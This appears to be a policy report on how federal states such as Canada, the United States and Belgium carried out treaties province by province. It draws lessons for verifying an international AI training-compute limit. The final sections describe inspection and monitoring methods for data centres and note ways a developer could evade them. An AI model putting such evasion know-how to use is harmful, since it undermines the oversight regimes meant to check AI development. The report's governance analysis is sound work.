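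### Canada's province-by-province accession

The 1980 Child Abduction Convention requires a country to send back a child whom one parent has wrongfully taken there, so that courts in the child's home country can decide custody. Canada was one of the first countries to apply it, beginning with four provinces in December 1983. The others followed as they became ready.

Canada did the same with the Hague conventions on intercountry adoption (1993) and child support (2007). The table shows how long each province took. For abduction and child support, it gives the date the convention began to apply. For adoption, it gives the date by which Canada had declared the province covered.

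| Province | Abduction (1980) | Adoption (1993) | Child support (2007) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manitoba | 1 December 1983 | December 1996 | 1 February 2024 |
| Ontario | 1 December 1983 | By December 1999 | 1 February 2024 |
| British Columbia | 1 December 1983 | December 1996 | 1 March 2024 |
| New Brunswick | 1 December 1983 | December 1996 | Not by March 2024 |
| Nova Scotia | 1 May 1984 | By December 1999 | Not by March 2024 |
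| Newfoundland and Labrador | 1 October 1984 | By October 2005 | Not by March 2024 |
| Quebec | 1 January 1985 | October 2005 | Not by March 2024 |
| Prince Edward Island | By November 1986 | December 1996 | Not by March 2024 |
| Saskatchewan | 1 November 1986 | December 1996 | Not by March 2024 |
| Alberta | 1 February 1987 | July 1997 | Not by March 2024 |

The abduction convention covered every province in just over three years. Quebec came under the adoption convention almost nine years after Canada ratified it. Canada took nearly sixteen years to join the child support convention, which applied to two provinces at first. The abduction dates are in the Polish government's *Declarations and reservations to the Convention*, and the adoption dates are in the Government of Canada's *Convention on Protection of Children and Co-operation in Respect of Intercountry Adoption*.

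Canada Gazette's *Order Fixing February 1, 2024 as the Day on Which Certain Provisions* (2023) describes how Canada joined the Hague Conference's child support convention. Federal and provincial officials had discussed the convention since 2007. Divorce is a federal subject, so Parliament amended the Divorce Act in 2019. British Columbia and Manitoba passed their own statutes in 2022, and Ontario did so in 2023. Manitoba and Ontario then asked the federal justice minister to ratify on their behalf, and Canada did so on 27 October 2023. A month later it extended the convention to British Columbia. More than half of Canada's population lives in these three provinces.

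Each province can also have its own offices and terms. When Canada extended the abduction convention to Quebec, for instance, the province's justice department became its central authority, according to the United Nations' *Convention on the Civil Aspects of International Child Abduction* (1984). Canada agreed to pay applicants' legal costs only to the extent that each province's legal aid scheme covered them.

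Other countries have to keep track of which provinces have joined. Britain's *Child Abduction and Custody (Parties to Conventions) Order 1986* lists partner countries, the territories to which each has extended the convention, and the date the convention took effect with each. A judge in London could use it to check whether the convention covered a child taken from Saskatchewan.

### The abduction convention in the United States

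The United States implemented the abduction convention through one federal statute, the International Child Abduction Remedies Act of 1988. The Act lets state and federal courts hear applications for a child's return, and no state had to pass its own legislation. Congress passed the Act in April, and the convention took effect across the country on 1 July. For the child support convention, 27 months passed between the federal statute and entry into force.

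The federal government could act alone on child abduction partly because a judge applying the convention mainly has to make one decision, whether the child must go back. Collecting child support can take many years of tracing parents and withholding wages, and state agencies already had the staff and records to do it. An AI agreement would include both kinds of task. A federal court could order a company to halt a prohibited training run, much as it orders a child's return. Keeping an accurate register of thousands of small chip clusters would be closer to collecting child support.

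### The Choice of Court Convention

The 2005 Choice of Court Convention applies when two businesses agree that a particular country's courts will settle their disputes. If a Texas company and a German supplier chose the courts of Hamburg, the convention would normally require a Texas court to decline the case and enforce the Hamburg judgment. The United States started the negotiations that led to the convention with a proposal in 1992.

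The United States signed the convention on 19 January 2009 but has not ratified it. The convention has been in force among other countries since 2015. *Recent U.S. Developments Concerning the Hague Judgments Convention and COCA* (Coyle, 2024) describes the main dispute as one over who should write the implementing law. State law has governed the enforcement of foreign money judgments since 1938, and the Uniform Law Commission wanted that to continue. It proposed parallel federal and state statutes, with the state statute applying in any state that had passed one.

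The State Department and the commission could not agree on which version federal courts should apply when they hear a case only because the parties come from different states or countries. The department was reluctant to send the convention to the Senate without the support of the commission, which was reluctant to endorse a plan that displaced state law. Brand (2026) argues in *The Case for a U.S. Declaration Under Article 22* that settling how to ratify and implement the convention within the United States has been at least as difficult as negotiating the text with other countries.

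After the United States ratified the child support convention, *The US Ratifies The Child Support Convention*, a post on the law blog Letters Blogatory, asked why the same method could not work for choice of court. It noted that child support already had federal oversight, whereas some lawyers wanted to put all recognition of commercial judgments under federal law. Money is probably also part of the reason, since Washington pays states to collect child support but has no similar payments to withhold from them over commercial judgments.

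The commission conceded on 18 July 2024, when its executive committee endorsed the convention and let the State Department decide how to implement it, subject to some conditions meant to preserve state law. The department's advisory committee discussed a draft statute that October, and officials prepared a bill and a report for the Senate in early 2025.

The convention was still unratified when Brand's article appeared in 2026. In August 2026 the newest treaty on the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's list dated from January 2025 and concerned legal assistance with the United Arab Emirates. This suggests that the president had not yet sent the choice-of-court convention to the Senate. The dispute over state law therefore explains the delay until 2024 better than the delay since. Ratification of a technical treaty with little voter support can take a long time even after its opponents withdraw.

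The commission was more flexible about another Hague treaty, the 2019 Judgments Convention, which covers many other court rulings. The commission would support a federal statute containing the treaty's minimum standards if people could still enforce foreign judgments under state law where the result met those standards. This works because the convention allows countries to be more generous than it requires, so a state law that helped foreign creditors more would not cause a breach.

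### Why partial coverage works for private law

When Ontario joined the child support convention, its orders became easier to enforce in 38 more jurisdictions, according to the Government of Ontario's *Ontario Helping More Families Collect Child Support* (2024). Parents in Saskatchewan gained nothing from this, and Saskatchewan's courts took on no new duties. Because the benefits and duties both stop at the provincial border, Ontario doesn't need Saskatchewan to join, and Saskatchewan can't get the benefits without accepting the duties.

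A province that stays out also disadvantages its own residents. Families whose payments come from abroad have a reason to lobby for the convention, and the federal government can add the province once the provincial legislature is ready. Until then, older arrangements may still help. Before the United States ratified the child support convention, it had arrangements with nine Canadian provinces and three territories, but not Quebec.

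Partial coverage leaves gaps. In 1986 a parent who wanted to keep an abducted child in Canada would have done better to take the child to Alberta, which had not yet joined the convention, than to Ontario, which had. This could be terrible for the family, but Ontario could still return other children. The convention becomes more useful with each province that joins, even if one never does. The *Hague Abduction Convention Country List*, which gives the dates on which the convention took effect between the United States and its partners, includes China only for Hong Kong and Macau, but even that coverage is valuable for a child in Hong Kong.

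### A training run in an uncovered province

An AI agreement that covered Hong Kong but not mainland China would be almost useless, because Chinese developers could keep training large models on the mainland. The same problem could arise inside a federation. If Canada accepted the MIRI draft's ban on training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP for every province except Alberta, a site there with 10,000 H100 chips could reach the limit in a little over a day, on the draft's assumptions about chip performance.

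If Alberta were the one province not covered, a dangerous model trained there would threaten Ontario as much as Alberta, so covering the other nine might provide much less than nine tenths of the protection.

The incentives also differ, since Alberta might gain data centres by staying out of an AI treaty, whereas Quebec families lose money when their province stays out of a child support treaty. Other countries would also have a poor remedy if Alberta allowed prohibited training, because they could respond in kind only by allowing it too, which would add to the danger. With child support, foreign courts can refuse to enforce the orders of a province that will not enforce theirs.

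Supporters of partial coverage could reply that Canada might otherwise stay out entirely, leaving all ten provinces uncovered. Covering nine would still give developers fewer places to go and let inspectors learn about most of the country's chips. This argument is strongest when the missing province has little computing capacity and few power stations. It is much weaker if developers can build there quickly, or if other countries treat all of Canada as safe and relax their controls on chip sales. It would also be difficult to check that Alberta had no large clusters without a right to inspect sites there.

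Canada took more than three years to bring every province under the abduction convention. During a similar delay under an AI agreement, a developer could plan and finish several training runs. The American declaration on child support would also be unsafe to copy, because it left out territories that do not take part in the federal programme. A similar exemption from a training ban would leave American territory where the ban did not apply.

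Partial coverage would suit other parts of an AI agreement. Parties might accept each other's safety tests, exchange incident reports or help each other obtain evidence. A province that stayed out would lose those advantages, as Saskatchewan does under the child support convention, while the others could start at once. Negotiators could let a federation add provinces gradually for these duties but require the limits on training to apply nationwide from the start.

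They could also make access to foreign markets depend on a province accepting the training limits. If other parties refused to buy AI services from companies that trained in uncovered provinces, a Calgary developer with customers abroad would have a strong reason to press Alberta to join. This would do less to restrain a company that kept its most capable model for internal use.

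## The record of environmental treaties

Pollution crosses provincial borders, so a province that ignores an environmental treaty can harm its neighbours, as could a province that ignores an AI agreement. Environmental treaties also tend to set numerical targets, so one can check whether a federation kept its promise. In the best-known American and Australian disputes, over migratory birds and the Tasmanian dam, the courts let the national legislature act alone. Canada and Belgium have had to rely more on their provinces and regions, with very uneven results. Some American states have tried to keep to a climate treaty that their national government left.

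### Canada and the Kyoto Protocol

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding limits on the greenhouse gas emissions of industrialised countries. Canada promised to cut its average emissions for 2008 to 2012 to 6% below their 1990 level. In *The Kyoto Protocol*, written for the Canadian Parliament, Stilborn (2002) explained that the provinces held most of the powers needed to meet this target, because they regulate land use, manufacturing and the production and use of energy. The federal government could tax, regulate trade between provinces and make it a crime to release toxic substances.

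Before the Kyoto conference, federal and provincial ministers had agreed that Canada should propose returning emissions to their 1990 level by 2010. The federal government then proposed a 3% cut without the provinces' agreement, and at the conference it accepted 6% after the United States moved towards tougher targets. Saskatchewan's premier complained mainly about the process, while Alberta's complained mainly about the target. According to Stilborn, the federal government's change of position gave the provinces a ready-made reason to distance themselves from the commitment.

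Five years of joint studies did not settle who would cut emissions. Quebec supported the Kyoto Protocol but walked out of a ministers' meeting in March 2000 when the others refused to give each province its own target. In May 2002 Alberta published a plan that measured emissions relative to the size of the economy, so total emissions could keep growing. That October, the provinces and territories jointly rejected the federal plan as inadequate and demanded that none of them bear the financial risk of federal climate promises. Prime Minister Jean Chrétien refused to call a meeting with the premiers, and Canada ratified the protocol in December.

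By then Canada's emissions were about 21% above their 1990 level, according to the Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *Lessons Learned from Canada's Record on Climate Change*. The government negotiated with individual provinces and drafted a trading system for large industrial emitters, according to *International Climate Change Policy in the Harper Era* (2012). It published the final draft in December 2005 and lost an election the next month. The new government did not intend to carry out the Kyoto Protocol. In 2007 the opposition parties, which together held a majority in the House of Commons, passed an act that required the government to publish annual plans for meeting the target. An environmental group sued to enforce the act, and the Federal Court ruled that enforcement was a matter for Parliament.

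The government published the plans, but its forecast of emissions cuts over the five years fell from 282 million tonnes in the 2007 plan to 27 million in the 2011 plan, according to the Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *Kyoto Protocol Implementation Act* (2012). Limits on industry were to supply over 85% of the cuts in the 2009 plan, but the government never introduced them. The auditors calculated that Canada would exceed its five-year allowance of 2,792 million tonnes by about 805 million, or 29%. Canada's emissions in 2012 were 18% higher than in 1990, based on figures in the Government of Canada's *Canada's Emission Trends 2014* (2014).

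Canada gave notice of withdrawal from the Kyoto Protocol in December 2011, and it took effect a year later, about two weeks before the five-year period ended. Environment minister Peter Kent said that staying in would mean spending about C$14 billion on foreign carbon credits (Curry and McCarthy, 2011, *Canada Formally Abandons Kyoto Protocol on Climate Change*). He also objected that the protocol did not limit emissions in the United States or China, according to the Canadian research institute IISD (2011). By leaving, Canada avoided the protocol's penalty for exceeding its target, which would have deducted the excess emissions, plus 30%, from its allowance for the next period.

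Provincial opposition explains only part of this failure. No province achieved a 6% cut, but Quebec's emissions were only 1% above that target and Saskatchewan's were 66% above it, according to the Montreal Economic Institute's *Have the Kyoto Protocol targets been respected?*. The federal government could have taxed emissions nationwide, and the Supreme Court later upheld a federal carbon price. After 2006 the main obstacle was that the federal government was unwilling to act.

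Canada could also have complied by buying allowances. In *Ex-post evaluation of the Kyoto Protocol*, Morel and Shishlov (2014) calculated that the 36 countries that stayed in cut their combined emissions by 24%, against a joint target of 4%. Much of the resulting surplus of allowances came from the collapse of heavy industry in eastern Europe before 1997. Provincial resistance therefore made compliance more expensive and less popular, but not impossible.

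### Acid rain in eastern Canada

In the 1980s, six nickel and copper smelters produced 60% of the sulphur dioxide emitted in eastern Canada, according to the Government of Canada's *Acid Rain* (1990). The gas turns into acid in the atmosphere and falls as acid rain, often hundreds of kilometres away. Provinces regulate smelters and power stations, so the federal government could not simply order them to cut emissions. But the provinces also suffered the damage. In Ontario and Quebec, 43% of lakes were vulnerable to acid, and some salmon rivers in Nova Scotia could no longer support salmon.

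The federal and provincial governments began in 1982 by agreeing on how much acid the environment could tolerate, 20 kilograms per hectare a year. In March 1984 their ministers agreed to halve emissions in eastern Canada to 2.3 million tonnes a year by 1994. By February 1985 they had settled how much each province would cut, which took less than a year partly because the cuts would come from a few known plants.

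The provinces then regulated those plants. Ontario had already ordered the company Inco to cut emissions from its Sudbury smelter from 1,072,000 tonnes a year to 646,000 by the end of 1982, and had capped emissions from the provincial electricity utility. Quebec required one type of smelter to halve its emissions by 1990. The government put the total cost at about C$1.5 billion, half of it for the smelters. The companies were to pay most of this, but the federal and provincial governments promised to help those that could not afford the equipment.

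Eastern Canada met the target in 1993, a year early, according to Nixon and Curran (1998), who wrote for the Canadian Parliament. Emissions probably fell by less than half, because the programme measured the cut from the emissions that regulations allowed in 1980. Nixon and Curran put Canada's actual emissions in 1980 at 4.6 million tonnes, about 80% of it from the east, which implies that eastern emissions fell by a little under 40%.

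The provincial promises also helped Canada negotiate with the United States, the source of much of its acid rain. The Government of Canada's *Reducing acid rain* describes the 1985 programme as the basis for seeking American cuts. In the 1991 Air Quality Agreement, Canada promised to keep the eastern provinces within the limit they had already accepted and to hold national emissions to 3.2 million tonnes from 2000. The United States promised to cut its emissions by about 10 million tons from their 1980 level. According to the Government of Canada's *CEPA Part V*, Canada's national emissions were 19% below the cap by 1995, and provincial regulations had ensured that the eastern provinces met their limit on time.

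However, the federal government's agreements with the provinces lapsed in 1994, even though Canada had promised the United States to maintain the eastern cap until 2000. The governments were still negotiating replacements in September 1998. The lapse did little harm, probably because the smelters had installed their new equipment and the provincial regulations remained in force. A similar lapse in an AI agreement would be more dangerous, since a developer could start a larger training run as soon as a province's limits expired.

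### The Montreal Protocol in Canada

The 1987 Montreal Protocol requires countries to phase out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, such as the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) once common in refrigerators and aerosols. In Canada, the federal government controls their manufacture and import under its environmental protection statute. In 1997 the Supreme Court ruled, by five votes to four, that the statute's controls on toxic substances were a valid use of Parliament's power over criminal law.

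The provinces handle much of what happens to the chemicals afterwards, such as leaks and the servicing of equipment. Federal rules on releases from refrigerators and air conditioners apply only on federal and Aboriginal land and to equipment owned by federal bodies, according to the Government of Canada's *Protecting the ozone layer*. To keep their rules consistent, the two levels of government adopted a national action plan in 1992. A working group chaired by the federal environment department, with members from every province and territory, coordinates the rules, according to a presentation by Gauvin.

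The Canadian Council of Ministers of the Environment (2001) reported that Canada had consistently met or exceeded its obligations. The council is made up of federal, provincial and territorial ministers, so it had reason to present the results favourably. But global consumption of the chemicals had also fallen by over 97%, according to Canada Gazette's *Ozone-depleting Substances and Halocarbon Alternatives Regulations* (2015).

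The Montreal Protocol greatly helped Canada comply by defining consumption as production plus imports minus exports, all of which the federal government controls. A province that neglected leaks would somewhat harm the ozone layer, but it could not by itself push Canada over its limit. The protocol was also easier to follow than the Kyoto Protocol, because only a few companies made CFCs and industry found substitutes fairly quickly.

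An AI agreement could use the same method for part of its rules. Canada imports its advanced AI chips, so federal customs officials could count them at the border and refuse permits for more than the agreement allowed. That would limit the country's total computing capacity without provincial legislation. Import controls would not show what the chips were used to train, so inspectors would still need access to the sites where they were installed.

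### Belgium's division of climate targets

The European Union sets each member state a target for emissions from buildings, road transport, agriculture and other sectors outside its main carbon market. Belgium's regions control much of what determines those emissions, so they and the federal government have to divide the national target. For the period from 2013 to 2020, they did not reach a political agreement until 4 December 2015, during the Paris climate summit. They turned it into a binding agreement in 2017, according to the IEA's *National Burden Sharing* (2022).

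Part of the difficulty was that missing its share could cost a region money. Flanders's energy minister, Bart Tommelein, warned the Flemish parliament that the region might have to buy surplus emission rights from Wallonia, as The Brussels Times reported in *Sharing the climatic load*.

The next period, from 2021 to 2030, also began without an agreement. Flanders raised its planned cut from 35% to 40% in November 2021, according to The Brussels Times' *Flemish government reaches long awaited climate agreement* (2021), but then refused to go further when Belgium's national target became 47% below 2005 levels. If Flanders produced 60% of the emissions covered by the target, in line with its share of the population, the other two regions would have had to cut theirs by more than 57% for Belgium to meet it.

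The dispute also held up money meant for climate policy. Just under €1.5 billion from the sale of carbon permits in 2021 and 2022 stayed in a blocked account because the governments had not agreed how to share it, according to The Brussels Times' *Flemish agreement paves the way for widespread 'burden sharing' on climate action*. Some regions had already budgeted for the money or spent it in advance.

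In October 2025 Belgium's governments approved a national climate plan, more than a year late. The European Commission had rejected an earlier version as inadequate. The approved plan aimed for a 42.7% emissions cut, short of the required 47%, according to the office of Alain Maron, the Brussels environment minister, quoted in *Belgium finalises national climate plan* (The Brussels Times). However, the damage was limited to the sectors the regions were arguing about, because power stations and large factories buy permits in the EU carbon market, whose rules applied to them throughout.

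A federation can get every region's consent to a mixed treaty and still spend years arguing over how to carry it out, because that consent does not settle how much each region will contribute.

### American states and the Paris Agreement

The United States joined the 2015 Paris Agreement on climate change and later promised to cut its emissions by 50–52% from 2005 levels by 2030. President Trump has withdrawn the country from the agreement twice. The second withdrawal took effect on 27 January 2026, according to Harvard's Environmental and Energy Law Program. Trump has also announced that the country will leave the 1992 United Nations climate convention, under which the Paris Agreement was adopted.

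On 1 June 2017, when Trump announced the first US withdrawal from the Paris Agreement, the governors of California, New York and Washington founded the U.S. Climate Alliance to keep pursuing the agreement's goals. It has since grown to two dozen governors, representing nearly 55% of the US population and 60% of the economy, according to the U.S. Climate Alliance (2025). Its members promise to track and report their progress, and the alliance publishes their emissions every year. Texas, which emits more than any other state, has never joined.

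Members of the United States Climate Alliance cut their combined net emissions by 19% between 2005 and 2022, according to *United States Climate Alliance reaffirms climate action* by One Click LCA, which sells carbon-accounting software. National net emissions fell by about 17% over the same period, largely because power companies replaced coal with gas and renewables. The states' own policies may therefore explain only a small part of the decline, and the states were still far from a 50% cut.

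US states have limited power to make commitments to foreign governments. The Constitution bars them from making treaties and requires the consent of Congress for their other agreements with foreign powers, although courts have not applied the consent requirement to every arrangement. In 2014 California linked its carbon market to Quebec's, so that companies in either place could use permits from both. The Trump administration sued in 2019, and a federal judge ruled for California the next year, partly because the state remained free to change or leave the arrangement. That freedom also makes such commitments less reliable. Ontario joined the shared market in January 2018, and a newly elected government took the province out that summer.

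In November 2026 the United States sent no official delegation to the UN climate summit in Antalya, Turkey. More than 120 state and local leaders went instead, according to Democracy Now!'s *As U.S. Boycotts U.N. Climate Talks, California Leads State/City Efforts* (2026), and Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed a partnership with Portugal. American politicians at the summit promised that the country would return to the Paris Agreement "with humility", according to Volcovici's *Absent officially, unofficially 'America is all in' at COP31* (2026).

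The Democrats' push at COP31 for a return to the Paris Agreement did not change the United States' legal position, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Democrats Press for Paris Agreement Return at COP31* (2026). The Democrats had just won control of Congress, but Gelles and Friedman's *The U.S. Quit Global Climate Talks* (2026) reports that they will have limited power over climate policy while Trump is in office. The U.S. exit from the 1992 UN climate convention is due to take effect in 2027. A future president would then have to rejoin the convention before rejoining the Paris Agreement, and lawyers disagree about whether rejoining the convention needs a new Senate vote.

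If the United States left an AI agreement, California could keep its reporting law in force and offer to share incident reports with foreign governments under a non-binding arrangement, unless Congress forbade it. But it could not admit international inspectors to sites in Texas or control chip exports. California's climate policies are useful even if Texas does nothing, because every tonne of carbon dioxide avoided reduces warming a little. A limit on AI training in California alone would be weaker because developers could train their models in other states, just as they could move to Alberta if a Canadian limit left it out.

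### Comparing the outcomes

The five cases compared in the table are too few to show which feature mattered most, and the two successes also involved pollution that was cheaper to stop.

| Case | Main sources | Agreement within the federation | Rule if a province, region or state did nothing | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acid rain, Canada | Six smelters made 60% of eastern emissions | Each province's cut settled in 1985, before the 1991 treaty | Mainly provincial rules | Target for 1994 met in 1993 |
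| Ozone, Canada | A few makers and importers | Shared plan in 1992 | Federal controls on manufacture and import | Duties met or exceeded |
| Kyoto, Canada | Vehicles, buildings, farms and industry | Provinces rejected the plan before ratification | No general federal limit | 18% above 1990 in 2012; target was 6% below |
| EU targets, Belgium | Vehicles, buildings and farms | Shares settled years late | EU rules for power stations and large factories only | 42.7% cut planned; 47% required |
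| Paris, United States | The whole economy | Two dozen governors, after federal withdrawal | None | Members 19% below 2005 in 2022; national target was 50–52% by 2030 |

If an agreement covers only the largest training runs, frontier AI shares the main advantage of the acid-rain programme, which is a small number of sources. A regulator could then write rules for each company, as Ontario did for Inco. If the agreement also covered clusters of 16 chips, the task would be more like regulating cars and furnaces, which Canada and Belgium struggled to do.

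A limit on training would also avoid much of the dispute among Belgium's regions. Each region wanted a smaller share of a national total, whereas a ban on training runs above a certain size applies equally everywhere, so there is nothing to divide. However, the MIRI draft would also move smaller clusters into large monitored sites. Some provinces would gain those sites and others would lose computing capacity, so their governments would probably want to negotiate over the locations. Canada's experience suggests doing this before ratification, because the eastern provinces had accepted their limits six years before the treaty with the United States and had little reason to resist it.

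Money would be harder to use for AI than it was for acid rain. Smelters could keep selling nickel and copper after installing new equipment, and governments only had to help pay for it. An AI developer cannot buy equipment that would let it train larger models within a limit on computation. Compensation for lost business could cost far more than C$1.5 billion, and a province that hoped for new data centres might also ask for compensation.

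Computation can be measured, as emissions can, but measurement alone does little to secure compliance. Canada measured its greenhouse gas emissions carefully, and its auditors reported months before the Kyoto period ended that it would miss its target, but this did not change the outcome. Annual reports also come too late for AI. A country that emits too much one year can emit less the next, but a prohibited model is hard to withdraw once a developer has trained and copied it. The advance reports and continuous monitoring in the MIRI draft would suit AI better.

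The ozone case shows the value of a national rule that does not depend on the provinces. For AI, national control of the chip trade could be such a rule. Canada's 2018 carbon-pricing statute, which sets a federal minimum, is a better model for the rest of an agreement. Parliament could similarly let Alberta supervise its own AI developers and send in federal inspectors if Alberta's programme fell short. Canada passed the 2018 statute almost sixteen years after it ratified the Kyoto Protocol. A federal fallback for AI would need to be in force before the agreement bound the country.

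## Inspections on the territory of states and provinces

The United States and Canada already admit international inspectors to private chemical plants and nuclear sites. For thirteen years, Soviet and then Russian inspectors watched the gate of a rocket factory in Utah. These visits depend almost entirely on federal officials. An AI agreement could use much of the same law, but its inspectors would have to find out what computers had been used for, which is harder than checking a tank of chemicals.

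### A chemical weapons inspection in Texas

The Chemical Weapons Convention lets inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) visit private plants that handle certain chemicals in large amounts. In the United States, the procedure for these inspections comes from a 1998 act implementing the convention and is now in Title 22 of the U.S. Code.

If the OPCW selects for inspection a plant near Houston that makes phosgene, a First World War poison gas now used to make plastics, it notifies the State Department. The department must send written notice to the plant's owner and operator within six hours or as soon as possible afterwards. The act does not require notice to the governor or any state agency. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that leads inspections of private plants, then asks the owner for consent.

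Under the U.S. Code, the owner may refuse an inspection "for any reason or no reason". The government then asks a federal judge for an administrative warrant, normally without the owner present. The judge must issue it promptly if a sworn statement shows, among other things, that the plant is subject to routine inspection and that the OPCW followed its procedures when choosing the plant. Anyone who wilfully blocks an authorised inspection breaks federal law.

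Federal employees escort the inspectors, and at least one of the escorts must be an FBI agent. The act bars staff of the federal environmental and workplace safety agencies from joining the visit, which keeps it from turning into a pollution or safety inspection. At the plant, company staff brief the inspectors for up to three hours, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *CWC Industry Inspection Preparation Handbook*. The inspectors then normally have up to 24 hours to tour the site, follow the production lines and compare the company's records with its declaration. The company can cover sensitive equipment, log off computers and plan routes that avoid secret processes. The lead federal escort decides whether a request for access is reasonable, and no sample may leave the United States for analysis.

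The first inspection of an American company under the Chemical Weapons Convention took place in May 2000, three years after the United States joined. The Bureau of Industry and Security had hosted 67 inspections by February 2006 and 100 by November 2008. It announced that no company had reported losing confidential information (*BIS Hosts Ceremony Marking Completion of 100 Industry Inspections*, 2008), though it was describing its own work. The bureau hosted 14 inspections in the 2023 fiscal year, according to its *FY 2023 Annual Report*. A later Commerce Department filing, *Supporting Statement for Chemical Weapons Convention Declaration and Report Handbook and Forms*, reports 21 in a year, at an average cost of $11,928 to the plant and $24,731 to the government.

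Congress set the strictest limits on these inspections. The Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act generally allows one routine inspection of a plant per year, and no more than 20 a year nationwide for the two least dangerous categories of chemicals. If an owner refuses a challenge inspection requested by another country, the government needs a criminal search warrant based on probable cause. The president can also refuse any inspection that may threaten national security, although the convention gives countries no right to refuse a challenge inspection. No country requested one in the convention's first 25 years, so this conflict has not arisen in practice.

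American states had much more influence over the destruction of the country's chemical weapons. OPCW inspectors, escorted by a federal defence agency, counted the weapons stored at the Blue Grass depot in Kentucky in April 2021, according to the Garrard Central Record's *Chemical Weapons Convention Inspection A Success*. But the plant that destroyed them needed state environmental permits, and local opposition to incineration had led Congress to pay for another method. The United States destroyed its last chemical weapons there in July 2023, eleven years after the convention's extended deadline. An AI agreement could divide control in a similar way, because federal officials could escort inspectors into a data centre but might need local permits to move chips into a new one.

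### Nuclear safeguards and a missile factory

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. Under the Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement, countries give the agency more information and let inspectors visit more places, usually at 24 hours' notice. The protocol has applied to the United States since January 2009. In the 2023 fiscal year, the Bureau of Industry and Security sent the IAEA an annual declaration with 298 changes and new activities. The Defense and Energy departments had first vetted the declared sites for national security concerns.

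Canada's protocol took effect in 2000. Its obligations differ from those of the United States, which may keep nuclear weapons and can exclude sites from inspection on national security grounds. Canada has promised not to make nuclear weapons and accepts inspection of all its nuclear material.

Both countries can ask for managed access, under which the operator restricts what inspectors see to protect commercial secrets, safety or information that could help others build weapons. An operator might cover a control panel or let inspectors take measurements from a doorway. The restrictions must not prevent inspectors from doing the work needed to establish that a site has no undeclared nuclear material or activity. At a data centre, an operator could similarly let inspectors count chips while keeping the screens covered, but this would not show what the chips had computed.

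Canada's provinces have little say over nuclear inspections, because Parliament placed nuclear facilities under federal jurisdiction. The federal regulator licenses them, and operators must admit IAEA inspectors. These requirements apply to the Darlington reactors too, so Ontario has no power to keep inspectors out, even though it owns the company that runs the plant. In 1993 the Supreme Court of Canada confirmed that even labour relations at Ontario's reactors were a federal matter.

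Continuous monitoring, which the MIRI draft would require at every declared data centre, also has an American precedent. The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty let Soviet inspectors live near a Hercules plant in Magna, Utah, that had made missile motors, and monitor what left it. They did so until 2001, while American inspectors did the same at a factory in Votkinsk, Russia. Hercules depended on federal defence contracts, so it had a strong reason to cooperate, but a cloud computing company with thousands of private customers might be less willing.

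### The Agreement States

The United States regulates most radioactive materials differently. Under the Atomic Energy Act, the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can hand its authority over certain materials to a state that signs an agreement with it. These Agreement States license and inspect the hospitals, factories and universities that use those materials. The NRC keeps control of all commercial reactors, research reactors and nuclear fuel plants, wherever they are, according to its *Backgrounder on Agreement States*.

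To join, a state must submit its laws, regulations, procedures and evidence of qualified staff. The NRC checks that the programme would protect the public and be compatible with its own, then publishes the proposed agreement for comment before the governor and the NRC's chairman sign it. Joint teams of federal and state staff review each programme about every four years, looking at staffing, licensing, inspections and incident response.

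Connecticut became the 40th Agreement State in September 2025 (Nuclear Regulatory Commission, *Connecticut Becomes 40th NRC Agreement State*). It took over regulation of several kinds of radioactive material, including uranium and plutonium, but only in amounts too small to sustain a chain reaction (Federal Register, 2025). By March 2026, Agreement States administered 14,916 of the country's 16,740 licences for radioactive materials, or 89%, including 1,323 in Texas (Nuclear Regulatory Commission, *Results of the Annual Count of Active Radioactive Material Licenses*, 2026).

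This arrangement avoids the anti-commandeering rule because states volunteer. It could suit an AI agreement that covered small clusters, with federal officials supervising the largest data centres and willing states registering university and business clusters. A federal agency built to host 20 inspections a year could not also handle the small clusters. If there were 5,000 clusters to inspect, visiting each one once would take it 250 years.

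States have been slow to join the NRC's Agreement State programme. Congress created it in 1959, but ten states still had no agreement in 2026, so the NRC remains the regulator there. An AI agreement would need the same federal fallback. It would also need reviews much more often than every four years, because a developer could finish many training runs before a review found that a state had stopped checking its clusters.

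### How inspectors could check an AI agreement

According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), inspectors need to confirm that developers used declared computing as they reported and to find any undeclared large-scale computing. The paper proposes six layers of checks, each of which could in principle expose a violation by itself.

Three of the layers are technical. Security features inside AI chips could record what the chips do. Devices on the cables between chips could copy the data that passes through, so that a trusted computer could compare it with what the developer reported. Sensors could measure power use, which inspectors could compare with the amount of computing the developer had declared. A developer who reported a small training run but used enough electricity for a large one would have to explain the difference.

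The other three layers, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence agencies, rely on people and could begin fairly soon. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined government could get around the technical layers until engineers make substantial progress on security and testing.

*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) similarly concludes that countries could not verify rules on data-centre computing today, but probably could after five years of serious effort. One design would put special verification hardware in data centres and create a separate data centre, trusted by both sides, to analyse confidential records. This would also get around a rule like the American ban on sending samples abroad, since the trusted data centre could be in the inspected country.

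Physical inspections need less preparation. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates them as usable now, but notes that they are labour-intensive and cannot provide continuous monitoring. Inspectors can compare serial numbers with a register, but they cannot tell from the chips alone whether last month's work was a permitted weather forecast or a prohibited training run.

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) objects that arms control relies on physical measurements that independent experts can check, and that AI has no comparable test to detect harmful behaviour before it happens. This objection applies mainly to bans on dangerous capabilities. The MIRI draft limits computation instead, for a similar reason. But a developer could comply with such a limit and still build a dangerous model, and Baker and colleagues accept that someone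 would have to show separately that the rule reduced the risk.

### Help needed from states and provinces

Technical studies tend to leave out legal questions. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), for example, classifies ways to verify and enforce AI agreements and covers their technical feasibility, but explicitly excludes legal, commercial and sovereignty obstacles. The table shows what each method would probably need from a state or province if the national legislature had passed an inspection statute.

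| Method | In a US state | In a Canadian province |
|---|---|---|
| Declarations and chip registers | Nothing for private owners; records from state universities | Nothing if the federal statute is valid; provincial laws if it is not |
| Tracking chip sales | Nothing | Nothing at the border; possibly provincial law for resale inside one province |
| Satellite images and intelligence | Nothing | Nothing |
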